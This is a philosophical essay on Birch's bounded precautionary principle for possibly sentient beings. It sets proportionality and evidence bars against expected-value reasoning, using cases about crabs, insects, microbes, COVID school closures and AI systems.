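Birch therefore relies on proportionality as well to answer the charge of inconsistency. He thinks critics exaggerate the problem, and he intends BAR and ACT to be proportionate in Steel's sense.

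### Consistency and efficiency

For Steel, a proportionate precaution has to meet two requirements:

- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly ones are preferable.

Birch describes efficiency in terms of side effects. A precaution should deal effectively with the threat while doing as little damage elsewhere as possible.

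Steel allows people to adjust the harm, the evidence and the remedy, so a precaution that fails under one version of the precautionary principle can pass under another. If it fails under every version, the principle cannot justify it. Steel's example is preemptive war. If no version can consistently support the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nobody can defend it by appealing to precaution.

The stunning requirement for crabs does well on the consistency test. Suppose the rule is that if sound experiments indicate that an activity causes severe suffering, a change that prevents it must be required. On Birch's reading of the evidence, boiling crabs alive triggers this rule. The stunning requirement would fail the test only if it triggered the rule too, which would take sound evidence that requiring stunners causes severe suffering somewhere. Driving the industry to a country with crueller methods would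 count, but someone would have to show that the move was likely, whereas under strong precaution it was enough to suspect it.

This needs an evidence standard for side effects, but BAR only covers whether an animal is sentient. Crabs abroad are as likely to be sentient as crabs at home, so they already meet BAR. The only doubt is whether the trade would move abroad.

On efficiency, stunning beats closing the fishery, which would also end live boiling but at a much higher cost. However, a leaflet asking cooks to be kind to their crabs costs less than either. The leaflet loses only because it does so little about the threat, and "effectively" doesn't settle how much a precaution has to do. (The PARC tests in Birch's later work include a separate test for this.)

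A total ban on decapod research does worse. If a bare possibility of serious harm is enough to trigger the rule, the ban fails the consistency test because it might deprive patients of a cure, as in Klein's example. If the rule requires sound evidence, the result depends on the research. If there is good evidence that one line of work on crabs will lead to a life-saving treatment, banning that work triggers the rule, so any ban that covers it fails. Banning research with no such prospects passes the consistency test but probably fails on efficiency, since anaesthetics and limits on the number of animals would prevent much of the suffering and let some of the work continue.

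Much depends on what the rule counts as a harm. If it counts only animal suffering, then nothing that happens to patients can trigger it, and a ban on research passes the consistency test no matter how many treatments patients lose. The efficiency test would still favour lighter measures where they were good enough, but otherwise the ban would pass both tests. Consistency prevents a rule from opposing the precautions it recommends, but it prevents excessive precautions only if the rule covers everyone they might seriously hurt.

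### A separate principle for each risk

Birch deliberately narrows the rule in this way in a 2017 reply to Klein. Birch thinks part of the problem is the assumption that a single precautionary principle applies to all decisions, and would prefer several principles, each "tailored to particular risks". The ASPP covers animal welfare, so it could never require anyone to experiment on decapods, however much patients stood to gain. It doesn't forbid the experiments either, because animal protection law can cover decapods without banning research on them. British law protects mice, for example, and scientists in Britain still experiment on them.

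The point about legal protection is a good answer to Klein, whose example goes straight from "decapods may be sentient" to "avoid using them for research", an inference that is not part of ACT.

The point about tailoring is less convincing, because it only moves the conflict from within one principle to between two. A health minister who accepts the ASPP will presumably accept a precautionary principle about public health too. If one principle requires a restriction and the other forbids it, the minister is no better off than with a single principle that did both. Birch admits that the ASPP would conflict with other precautionary principles if there were a credible risk that extending animal welfare law would cause an environmental or public health catastrophe, but he responds that "there is no such risk".

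Steel criticises two similar proposals. Per Sandin suggests that precaution always concerns whatever danger is salient in the context. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics as a precaution, the salient danger is infection, not the evolution of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that resistance obviously matters to whether surgeons should prescribe antibiotics as a precaution, and that keeping it "off screen" is the mistake critics of precaution complain about. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposes many precautionary principles for different circumstances. Steel asks what makes them all precautionary, and argues that either they have something substantive in common after all or the label is empty.

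Birch can answer the question about the label. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) says that precautionary principles are united by a commitment not to let scientific uncertainty paralyse policy, an idea he credits to Steel. But this commitment doesn't help a minister whose principles conflict. Steel's complaint about "off screen" harms is harder to answer. Birch avoids it only by looking at the other side of the decision and finding nothing terrible there, so the reply to Klein depends on the facts of each case.

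For crabs the facts seem to favour Birch, since the main downsides of protecting them are higher food prices, some lost jobs and more paperwork. Insects are a harder case. In 2017 Birch accepted that protecting fruit flies would bring a very large amount of research under regulation for the first time. "So be it", Birch wrote, if that was where the evidence led, though regulators should keep the approval process simple and attend carefully to cost-effectiveness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) report in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that Birch now counts all adult insects as sentience candidates, so in Birch's view the evidence has led there. Slower research on flies would not be a catastrophe like a pandemic, but it could delay treatments that save lives, so it is no longer enough to say that precaution carries no serious risk.

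### Which creatures clear the bar?

An evidence bar that is too low can also cause paralysis, because so many creatures meet it that everything people do harms some of them. The psychologist Arthur Reber's position comes close to this. His 2017 commentary on Birch, *What if all animals are sentient?*, relies on a theory called the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, under which every animal is sentient. Birch reads Reber as believing that single-celled organisms also meet BAR.

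Birch worries that the view that microbes can suffer soon becomes "a counsel of despair". If our own immune systems kill billions of sentient bacteria every day, there seems little reason to worry about fishing. According to Birch, Reber responds by weighing the welfare benefits of protecting a species against the burdens on humans. The dilemma would lead us to expect this, because someone who thinks every organism meets the evidence bar has to weigh benefits against burdens to get anything done.

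Birch prefers to keep the microbes out. The best evidence for them concerns *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism. In the early 1900s Herbert Jennings watched stentors respond to a stream of irritating particles. A stentor would bend away several times, then reverse the beating of its hairs to drive the particles off, then contract into its tube for longer and longer periods, and finally tear itself loose and swim away. In 1961 Vance Tartar added that recently fed cultures seemed more likely to tolerate the particles and keep feeding, while hungry stentors tended to leave at once. Birch concedes that this looks like a trade-off, the same kind of evidence that the hermit crabs provide.

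But Tartar was reporting personal observations, not a statistically significant experimental result, and the effect might be mechanical, if feeding simply gets in the way of letting go. So his report doesn't meet BAR. Birch doesn't object to anecdotes in general, but when governments make animal welfare law, industry and welfare groups distrust each other's witnesses, so they need a standard of evidence that both sides can check. Birch accepts that if scientists adopted a stricter standard of statistical significance, as some psychologists have proposed, Elwood's results on crabs might also fall short, and researchers would have to repeat the experiments with larger samples.

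If good experiments confirmed Tartar's observation, that one indicator would call for urgent research. If several more followed, lawmakers would have to choose between giving stentors some basic protection and removing those indicators from the list because creatures without nervous systems have them. Birch is not sure which would be right. Removing trade-offs would be awkward because the case for crabs depends heavily on them. Raising the evidence bar whenever an inconvenient organism meets it will limit how many qualify, but people need a reason for raising it other than the inconvenience.

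The 2021 review by Birch and colleagues used a more demanding test. It has eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour, such as tending wounds or seeking out painkillers after an injury. If scientists are highly confident that a group of animals meets at least five, the evidence counts as strong enough for animal welfare law to treat the group as sentient.

Defenders of this threshold cite the United States' decision in 1970 to extend its Animal Welfare Act to birds. On the research available in 1969, birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Today adult flies and adult cockroaches meet six. If Americans were right to protect birds then, the defenders argue, a threshold of five can hardly be too low. One might object that people in 1970 already had good reason, apart from the experiments, to think that birds were sentient. The defenders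 reply that it was much easier then to regard birds as automata, because behaviourism was still influential and many people thought that consciousness required a neocortex, which birds lack.

The 1970 law is a limited precedent because it left out birds in research and on farms, where protection would have been most burdensome. It supports protecting animals on weak evidence when the burden is small, but gives little guidance for cases where the burden is large. If the precedent does justify protection on weak evidence, it also makes paralysis more of a worry, because there are roughly ten quintillion insects and people can hardly farm, build or drive without killing some.

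Birch's 2024 framework guards against paralysis better because very little follows automatically from meeting the evidence bar. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. If the possibility is worth pursuing but the evidence is too thin, Birch recommends more research instead of guesswork. Decision-makers who create risks of suffering for a candidate must consider which precautions would be proportionate, but they need not adopt any. Birch imagines discovering that dust mites are sentience candidates and deciding that no measure to help them would be proportionate.

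A duty to *consider* precautions for ten quintillion insects doesn't forbid anyone to drive. But if meeting the evidence bar creates only a duty to consider precautions, the proportionality test alone determines what is forbidden.

### Can the bar be neutral?

Birch wants a framework that people can accept whatever they believe about the nature of consciousness. In *Walking the Tightrope*, the philosopher Farhan Lakhany (2026) argues that such a framework cannot also guide action. The test case is biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. If Birch's evidence bar is neutral about biopsychism, every living thing becomes a sentience candidate and the framework guides nobody. If the bar requires the kind of scientific evidence that plants and microbes lack, the framework does guide action, but it is no longer neutral, because a biopsychist thinks that this evidence is irrelevant.

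Lakhany says that Birch admits biopsychism into the "zone of reasonable disagreement", while Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that Birch excludes it as merely speculative. In policymaking, at least, Birch plainly sets biopsychism aside. Birch thinks policymakers should consider only views that have built up enough evidence, all of which give a crucial role to the forebrain, the midbrain or something that works like them. Birch hopes that biopsychists can accept this for now, as long as they recognise that their own view is speculative.

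Some biopsychists will not accept that, so Lakhany is right that the bar isn't neutral. Birch admits that calling something a sentience candidate involves a value judgement, but Lakhany's complaint is about a theoretical judgement about what counts as evidence.

Birch points out that doctors remove organs from registered donors who are brain dead, although the rest of the body may still be alive. If biopsychism deserved a hearing in court, someone could argue that the donor's body might suffer during the operation. Courts don't entertain this argument, and Birch is glad that they don't. A biopsychist could still support organ donation because it saves lives. But most people don't see it as a trade-off between the needs of a kidney patient and the feelings of the donor's body, because they think a body without a working brain has no feelings. So they already accept an evidence bar that isn't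 neutral.

Lakhany's argument therefore shows that Birch's evidence bar isn't fully neutral, but it doesn't bring back the paralysis, because a bar can be usable without being neutral. Birch still has to justify where he draws the line. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong fairly ask why, if biopsychism is too speculative, theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain are credible enough to count. The answer matters a great deal because Birch's case for insects relies partly on a brain structure that plays a similar role to the midbrain.

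### Closing the schools

An evidence bar cannot help when there is good evidence of serious harm on both sides. Birch's example is school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In March 2020 advisers urged the UK government to close schools so that hospitals would not run out of intensive care beds. Sarah Lewis and colleagues later objected that closures put children at grave risk of lost learning, isolation, worse mental health, abuse and a shorter life. They concluded that the precautionary course was to keep schools open. The two sides appealed to precaution to support opposite policies, and neither relied on a far-fetched possibility.

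Under Steel's consistency test, if closing schools and keeping them open would both trigger the rule, it cannot recommend either. Another version of the principle might be able to, but if none can, precaution justifies neither policy. The principle no longer forbids every option, so this isn't strictly paralysis, but a government that wants to know what to do is not much better off.

Birch goes further and proposes that we first look for a "Goldilocks response" that is proportionate to both risks and doesn't neglect one to control the other. If there isn't one, he proposes that we judge which risk is more severe and give it priority.

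Invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the government will tolerate at most a 20% chance of each disaster.

| Policy | Hospitals overwhelmed | Severe, lasting harm to many children |
|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 60% | 5% |
| Lockdown, schools open | 15% | 10% |
| Lockdown, schools closed | 5% | 50% |

A lockdown with the schools open keeps both risks within the limits, so it is the Goldilocks response. The UK tried this in November 2020. Now suppose that a more infectious variant triples the chance of overwhelmed hospitals, to 45% in a lockdown with schools open and 15% in one with schools closed. Every policy now breaks one of the limits. If both limits are absolute, no policy is permissible, so the government has to relax one of them. The UK closed its schools again in January 2021, as the Alpha variant spread.

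Relaxing one limit and not the other means deciding that one group's risk matters more, which is hard to call anything but weighing. Birch hardly denies this, and describes the last step as a "value judgement". Birch's complaint about March 2020 is that the advisers' weighing of harm to children against harm to patients was implicit and relied on their own values, when the public should have had a say.

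So weighing comes back only when no option satisfies both limits. In the original table, someone who thought overwhelmed hospitals ten times as bad as the harm to children, and added up the expected harms, would close the schools from the start. Birch's first step keeps them open, because the test there is whether a policy does enough about each risk, not whether it has the lowest total expected harm. (Whoever sets the limits at 20% may already have done some weighing.) The last step need not involve a sum either. Birch doubts that there is any common unit for comparing a child's lost schooling with a patient's lost hospital bed, but thinks people can still judge which matters more.

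The result for crabs is reassuring, because stunning them lets people keep eating crab and spares the animals most of the pain, if they feel any. That is close to a Goldilocks response. Such a response will often be harder to find for insects, because some of what people do to them, such as killing crop pests, is meant to harm them.

### Over-attribution and AI

According to *The Edge of Sentience*, the harms of treating a non-sentient being as sentient are often "much less serious", and easier to control, than those of the opposite mistake. Żuradzki asks for a domain-sensitive justification, which is most needed for artificial intelligence, where this claim looks weakest.

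Kaczmarek (2026) argues in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* that the harms of over-attribution are more likely in the short term than those of under-attribution, because they are already happening. For example, conversations with a chatbot can feed someone's delusions ("AI psychosis"), and people may divert care and resources from beings who clearly need them to relationships with software. Kaczmarek grants that under-attribution could turn out to be worse, but thinks it is hypothetical for now.

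The estimates Kaczmarek cites vary widely. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue for taking AI welfare seriously, tentatively suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance that some AI will have moral standing by 2030. AI researchers in a survey published in 2025 put the chance that some AI system had subjective experience at 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a system might have subjective experience without finding any of it pleasant or unpleasant.

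The evidence bar helps somewhat. A chatbot's report that it is in pain is poor evidence of pain because, as Kaczmarek explains, a model trained on vast amounts of human writing will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe Birch's position, an AI system becomes a sentience candidate if it has the computational features that certain theories link to consciousness. One such theory is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the system makes it available to many of its parts at once. A chatbot's moving complaints are not enough to meet the bar. For systems below the bar, only the risk of over-attribution remains, so there is no conflict.

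For a system that clears the evidence bar, the remaining test is whether a particular precaution would cause serious harm. Many of the harms Kaczmarek describes arise when users decide for themselves that a chatbot has feelings. A company that quietly changed its training methods to avoid possible suffering would add little to these harms. A law against switching off candidate systems could add a lot, because it would give official support to the users' belief and could leave people unable to stop a dangerous machine. The change in training might well pass Steel's consistency test and the law fail it, even though both are precautions against the same risk.

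Kaczmarek also offers something like a Goldilocks response. People can have reasons not to abuse a chatbot that don't depend on its moral status, such as concern for their own character or a dislike of acting out violence even symbolically. If people acted on these reasons, they would spare a sentient system some mistreatment without encouraging anyone to believe that it has feelings. This seems right, but it covers only how users behave. If a system suffers, it might do so during training, when no user is present.

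When no response deals with both risks, Birch's last step is to ask which is worse. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that precaution alone cannot answer this. Caution means restricting fishing if we most want to spare fish pain, but waiting for stronger evidence if we most want to protect the livelihoods and liberty of people who fish. The comparison is harder with AI, because over-attribution is already doing moderate harm, while under-attribution will probably do none but might do enormous harm. A regulator who considers only how bad each mistake could be will put under-attribution first, and one who considers only how likely each is will put over-attribution first. A sensible regulator would consider both and need some way to combine them.

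## Does proportionality turn precaution into expected-value weighing?

People usually take account of both how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is by multiplying the two, as in expected-value reasoning. Critics suspect that anyone who applies a proportionality test carefully will end up doing the same.

Bounded precaution depends on how strong the evidence of sentience is, how bad the suffering would be, how much of it the precaution would prevent, and what downsides the precaution would have. Expected-value reasoning already uses all of these, so a critic can ask what precaution adds. Either it always agrees with expected value, or it sometimes recommends a measure whose downsides outweigh its expected benefit or rejects one whose expected benefit outweighs its downsides. In the second case, it recommends the worse option by its defenders' own estimates, and they need a good reason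 for that.

### The threshold

Suppose a precaution costs 3 units and would prevent suffering with a badness of 50, if the animal is sentient. The rule for stunning crabs was to take the precaution when the probability of sentience exceeds *C*/*H*, which here is 3/50, or 0.06. If the probability is 0.1, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is 2 more than the cost.

| | Animal is sentient | Animal is not sentient |
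|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −3 | −3 |
| Do nothing | −50 | 0 |

One can also think of this as a choice between two possible mistakes. Doing nothing for a sentient animal is 47 units worse than protecting it, and protecting a non-sentient animal is 3 units worse than leaving it alone. Call the cost of under-attribution *M* and the cost of over-attribution *F*. The precaution is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives

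*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*) = 3/(3 + 47) = 0.06.

The threshold is low because under-attribution is about sixteen times as bad as over-attribution in this example. If the precaution prevented only half the suffering, its expected benefit would be 2.5, the threshold would rise to 0.12, and the precaution would no longer be worth its cost.

For AI, the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes may be much less favourable to precaution, since Kaczmarek doubts that over-attribution is the safer mistake there. Kaczmarek cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 put the probability that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%. Suppose it was exactly 10%, and that a conscious model would also be sentient. Treating the models as sentient would then be better only if under-attribution were more than nine times as bad as over-attribution. At a probability of one in a thousand,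 it would have to be more than 999 times as bad.

The usual argument for respecting the threshold is that ignoring it leads to worse results over many decisions. Suppose there are a hundred unrelated groups of animals, each with a 10% chance of being sentient. Protecting them all at 3 per group would cost 300 and prevent about 500 units of suffering. At 8 per group, the government would spend 800 to prevent the same 500. This argument is weaker for a single group such as crabs, because whether one crab can feel pain is not independent of whether the others can. If crabs can't feel pain, stunning millions of them prevents no suffering.

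### Ng's argument

Ng calls Birch's contrast between precaution and weighing expected costs against benefits "misleading, if not almost opposite to the correct position". We are cautious about bombs on planes because the possible loss is enormous. But if we can't try on clothes in a sale, it makes sense to guess the size when the discount is big enough, because a shirt that doesn't fit is no disaster. So when we decide that a situation calls for precaution, we have already weighed costs and benefits, at least roughly.

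Ng also considers what to do when we are very unsure of the probability itself, for example when we can say only that the chance of serious suffering is between 0.00001% and 90%. For a cheap measure, such as a minimum cage size for chickens, Ng thinks inaction makes sense only if the chance is well below about 0.01%. The chance could be that low, but it is probably higher, so we should act until someone shows beyond reasonable doubt that it is that low.

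This argument is sounder than it may look, because expected value depends only on the average probability, and a few high possibilities raise that average a lot. One could object that the range contains several orders of magnitude below 0.01%, so we have no reason to put most of our confidence above that figure. But someone who thought every tenfold step between 0.00001% and 90% equally likely would still have an average probability of nearly 6%. Ng's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on exactly how we spread our confidence, as long as we take the higher probabilities seriously.

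Ng does want to change Birch's rules, though. BAR requires at least one good experiment, which may be a demanding standard for some animals. If a precaution imposes little burden and the possible suffering is severe, it may be sensible to act before anyone has done the experiment. Ng would therefore treat meeting BAR as sufficient but not necessary for action, and would vary the evidence required according to how severe the suffering could be and how burdensome the precaution is.

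The argument assumes welfarism, the view that only the welfare of sentient beings is valuable in itself. Ng defends this view elsewhere, but many people who want to protect crabs don't hold it.

### Birch's reply

Birch accepts much of this. He is sympathetic to the idea that precautionary principles are justified because they maximise expected welfare over the long run, and to making expected welfare the overarching goal of animal welfare science and policy. On this reading, BAR is a rule of thumb for judging whether the probability of sentience is above the threshold.

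Birch adds two qualifications. First, the ASPP does not depend on utilitarianism or any other ethical theory. It expresses the common-sense idea that we should give animals the benefit of the doubt, which people can reach in different ways. Someone who believes in duties or rights might say we have a duty to protect animals from unnecessary suffering, which includes giving special priority to credible risks of very bad outcomes. Second, Birch wants a principle of intermediate generality, broader than a rule about a single case but more specific than "Maximize expected utility!", which is too general to tell policymakers much.

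Birch's other qualification is about measurement. To compare expected welfare, we would have to weigh what crabs gain from legal protection against what people lose through higher prices, fewer jobs and less research. Birch thinks the protection is worth these losses, but he calls this a qualitative judgement and doesn't claim to have calculated it. He asks how much a human would have to benefit to offset the suffering of a single crab, and in what unit anyone could measure both. Arguments about this could go on indefinitely while the crabs stay unprotected. The ASPP avoids them by setting a default standard of evidence and calling for action once the evidence meets it. Birch describes this as a "shortcut" decision procedure, for cases where people need to act quickly and a full analysis would stall.

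### Is a shortcut still a rival?

Someone who maximises expected value can agree with much of this, because delaying action to calculate can lose value too. Suppose the precaution in the table has an expected benefit of 5 units a year and a burden of 3, for a net gain of 2. If a commission spends ten years debating how to compare crabs with people, the delay loses 20 units of expected value. Unless the commission's findings are likely to be worth more than that, the maximiser should act now.

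A harder case arises if the calculation can be done after all and conflicts with the shortcut. Suppose a careful analysis that everyone accepts shows that protecting some order of animals does more harm than good, even though the order meets BAR. If Birch would follow the analysis, the shortcut was only a convenient way of pursuing expected welfare. If he would still protect the animals, he needs a further reason, such as a duty to them. His complaint that the arguments never end supports using the shortcut only while they continue.

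But Birch may have a deeper worry, that there might be no correct way to compare a crab's suffering with a person's job. If so, waiting for a better calculation would be pointless. This would help him against Ng but undermine his own sympathy for Ng's justification, because it makes no sense to say that the ASPP maximises the total of crab and human welfare if the two have no common measure.

Even if comparisons between species are possible, uncertainty about them can make the result of an expected-value calculation depend on the unit chosen. The LessWrong discussion of *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* covers a puzzle raised by the writer Brian Tomasik. Suppose you can help either two elephants or one human, and you think helping the elephants is equally likely to be worth half as much or twice as much as helping the human. If you fix the value of helping the human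 at 100, helping the elephants is worth either 50 or 200, which averages 125, so you should help the elephants. If you fix the value of helping the elephants at 100, helping the human is worth either 200 or 50, which also averages 125, so you should help the human. A commenter there points out that giving the human a larger value in one scenario works like giving that scenario a higher probability. The same problem can arise when we compare people with crabs, so anyone who uses an expected-value calculation needs to defend the unit as well as the probabilities.

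Sometimes the unit makes no difference. With a cost of 3 and a probability of 0.1, the precaution is worth taking whenever the suffering has a badness of more than 30. If every reasonable comparison puts it above 30, nobody has to choose between them. But if reasonable comparisons range from 10 to 500, expected value gives no answer until someone decides how much weight each comparison deserves. Birch's rule does give one, because the evidence either clears the bar or it doesn't. So the shortcut can settle some decisions that expected value leaves open. (Birch has since gone further and argued that there is very often no appropriate common currency at all.)

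### What "reduces to" could mean

People who say that precaution reduces to expected value may mean that the two always give the same verdicts, that expected value is the reason for following precautionary rules, or that anyone who follows such a rule is really calculating expected values. These three claims are independent, though they are easy to confuse.

Expected value can justify a rule without deciding each case under it. A government might set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour because it expects the limit to prevent more harm than it causes. The limit still applies on an empty road at night, when driving at 35 might have the higher expected value, and drivers can follow it by reading the sign, without calculating anything. The same precautions can also have different justifications. An animal rights lawyer and a welfare economist could recommend identical precautions for every species,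 for completely different reasons.

The dilemma depends on the claim about verdicts, because step 6 is only about which options a rule permits. Ng's argument is mainly about justification, so it doesn't establish step 6. Ng's proposal to move the evidence bar suggests that the verdicts of BAR and expected value currently differ, since otherwise there would be no reason to move it. Birch's point that people can justify the ASPP without utilitarianism doesn't refute step 6 either, because rules with different justifications can still agree about every case.

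Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong offer a test of whether a precautionary rule is distinctive. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is distinctively precautionary, because the expected loss is only 5. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 isn't, because the expected loss is 10 and anyone who maximises expected value would do the same. They find it unclear whether Birch wants precaution in the stricter sense illustrated by the first case.

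*The Edge of Sentience* opens with its main example, Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was not conscious and kept her intubated for months without sedation. Most readers will conclude that doctors should give such patients the benefit of the doubt. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that sedation is such a small burden compared with months of agony that even a small chance of consciousness justifies it on expected value alone. Rough ranges of probability and harm are enough in a case this clear. The example therefore doesn't settle whether precaution differs from expected-value weighing. To find out, we would need cases where protection is a heavy burden and the chance of sentience is small.

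### What a utility function shows

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign numbers called utilities to the outcomes so that the person always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. A critic might conclude, without looking at any cases, that every consistent regulator already weighs costs and benefits, including one who claims to follow a precautionary principle.

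Suppose a regulator gives up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500. If these numbers measure welfare, that is twice the expected loss. But we can assign the harm a utility of −1,200 and the sacrifice a utility of −10. The 1% risk then has an expected utility of −12, so the sacrifice is the better option and the regulator counts as maximising expected utility.

We inferred the figure of 1,200 from the regulator's choice. It doesn't show that the suffering is worse than we thought, and the regulator may never have thought in numbers at all, since a choice can fit a formula that nobody used to make it. Cost-benefit analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with estimates of costs and benefits and using them to decide what to choose.

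If any consistent pattern of choice counts as maximising expected value, then "precaution is just expected value" is true of consistent precaution but doesn't help us decide how much to spend on crabs. To make the claim informative, the critic has to specify what the numbers measure. Ng specifies net welfare, treating being rational as equivalent to maximising expected net welfare and citing an earlier paper for the equivalence. This equivalence is a substantial claim that the theorem doesn't prove.

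The theorem doesn't cover every precautionary rule either. Someone who would never accept a higher chance of severe suffering for any benefit violates the theorem's continuity condition, so no ordinary utility function represents their choices. This condition resembles the Archimedes condition in Peterson's proof.

### Sebo's principles

The philosopher Jeff Sebo contrasts precaution with expected value more directly than Birch does. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for dealing with beings who might be sentient:

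- The *incautionary principle* permits us to treat them as non-sentient.
- The *precautionary principle* requires us to treat them as sentient.
- The *expected value principle* requires us to multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were.

Suppose again that an animal has a 10% chance of being sentient and that its suffering would have a badness of 50. Under the incautionary principle we may count this suffering as 0, under the precautionary principle we count it as 50, and under the expected value principle we count it as 5. If protection costs 3, the precautionary and expected value principles both favour it. If protection costs 20, only the precautionary principle does. If it costs 60, neither does, because treating an animal as sentient doesn't require protecting it whatever the cost.

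Sebo's precautionary principle takes costs into account without becoming expected-value weighing, so counting costs isn't enough to make two rules the same. To defend the dilemma, the critic has to rely on step 5, the claim that expected value is the only defensible way of comparing risks and costs.

That claim has some merit here. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two animals from equal suffering, and one is 90% likely to be sentient while the other is 10% likely. The precautionary principle treats them as equally important, which seems wrong. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) leaves open which principle to accept, but suggests considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, other things being equal, prioritising those more likely to matter. It is hard to see why likelihood should affect priority unless it affects how much a being's interests count, as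 it does under expected value.

According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle* is also officially neutral, but one chapter is titled "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". They doubt that he means this literally. A one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will happen. We also can't assume two harms that exclude each other, such as an animal dying now and feeling pain later.

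The expected value principle is also less tied to utilitarianism than Birch's reply to Ng might suggest. Sebo defines it in terms of moral value, not welfare, so someone who thinks sentient beings have rights could apply it too. A principle can therefore be neutral between ethical theories and still be an expected value principle.

### Is expected value the moderate option?

Expected-value weighing discounts each animal's suffering by the probability that the animal can suffer, which makes it sound moderate. The discount meaningfully reduces the weight given to one crab, but it may hardly matter for very large populations, because the total can still be large after discounting.

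Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the hypothesis that an insect has at least one-millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Together, the world's ten quintillion insects would then have as much of this capacity as ten trillion humans. If we think there is only a 10% chance that insects are sentient, we still have to count them as equivalent to one trillion humans, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. We would have to lower the probability to about 0.08% to bring their total weight down to humanity's.

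The same arithmetic applies to everyday activities. Sebo reports that humans kill quadrillions of insects a year with insecticides. On these assumptions, if the harm of poisoning is proportional to the capacity for suffering, poisoning one quadrillion insects is as bad as poisoning a hundred million people. Nematodes are less likely to be sentient, since each has only a few hundred neurons, but by one estimate they have more neurons in total than any other kind of animal.

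AI systems could make the numbers even larger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful artificial minds, with a modest human population working as their janitors. In expectation that is a trillion happy minds, so someone who maximises expected welfare would need a reason not to build such a planet.

Whether expected value is moderate depends on what we compare it with. Sebo's precautionary principle would give the insects ten times as much weight as expected value does, and the artificial minds a hundred times as much. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck examines several formal theories of risk aversion. According to this analysis, an aversion to worst-case outcomes favours numerous animals with a low probability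 of sentience even more strongly than expected value does. But an aversion to making no difference favours animals that are more certain to be sentient, because money spent on insects may well achieve nothing. So caution can give insects either more or less weight than expected value does.

Expected-value weighing looks radical compared with Birch's bounded precaution. Birch's framework excludes nematodes for now and lets people decide that no measure for a given animal would be proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that this moderation comes from human bias rather than his principles. They ask why it wouldn't be proportionate to raze London, given how many insects and other animals die there every year. They calculate that if insects have a 10% chance of one-millionth of human sentience, a panel that represented all interests fairly would have about a hundred members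 speaking for insects for each one speaking for people.

If human interests count for more because human minds are more sophisticated, then the interests of an AI system with a still more sophisticated mind could count for more than ours. It would be suspiciously convenient if the extra weight stopped at the human level.

There are other ways to avoid the radical conclusions. Sebo notes that we might permissibly ignore negligible risks, but this abandons expected value when probabilities are very small, and a 10% chance of insect sentience is not negligible. In *The Moral Circle*, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, he also appeals to special relationships, to how little we know about helping distant creatures, and to policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. It's also unclear whether insects' lives contain more pleasure than pain, particularly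 as so many die young, so we can't tell from their numbers alone whether to want more insects or fewer. These replies matter, but most of them depend on the facts. They make razing London a bad idea for now, but a believer in expected value would have to reconsider if the facts changed.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

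A defender of bounded precaution faces a similar choice. If razing London is disproportionate whatever the totals, proportionality differs from expected value, and the defender has to explain what it is. If razing London would be proportionate given the right totals, accepting the principle could commit people to measures far more drastic than stunning crabs.

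## When do bounded precaution and expected value disagree?

Bounded precaution and expected value often agree, as they do about sedating Kate Bainbridge. According to *Dangers on both sides*, an essay on AI sentience, both also favour ending the mistreatment of chickens on factory farms. They disagree when a precaution is too burdensome given the probability of sentience, or when the probability is tiny but the possible harm is enormous.

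### A case in each direction

For Case 1, suppose sound experiments have found two credible indicators of sentience in farmed snails, so their order meets BAR, but the best estimate of the probability that they are sentient is only 5%. If they are sentient, the current farming method causes suffering with a badness of 100. A gentler method would prevent all of it at a cost of 8, and nothing cheaper would work.

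| | Sentient (5%) | Not sentient (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler method | −8 | −8 |
| Present method | −100 | 0 |

The present method has an expected value of 0.05 × −100 = −5, which is better than the gentler method's −8, so someone who maximises expected value keeps the present method. Birch's 2017 rules require the gentler method, at least on his own reading of "cost-effective", because it prevents a serious harm at the lowest cost.

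Case 2 is about a vast population of microbes. No sound experiment suggests that they can suffer, but a cautious official puts the probability at one in a million. If they can suffer, the total badness would be one billion because there are so many of them, and a measure costing 8 would prevent it. Doing nothing has an expected value of −1,000, so maximising expected value requires the measure. Birch's rules don't require it, because BAR excludes the microbes.

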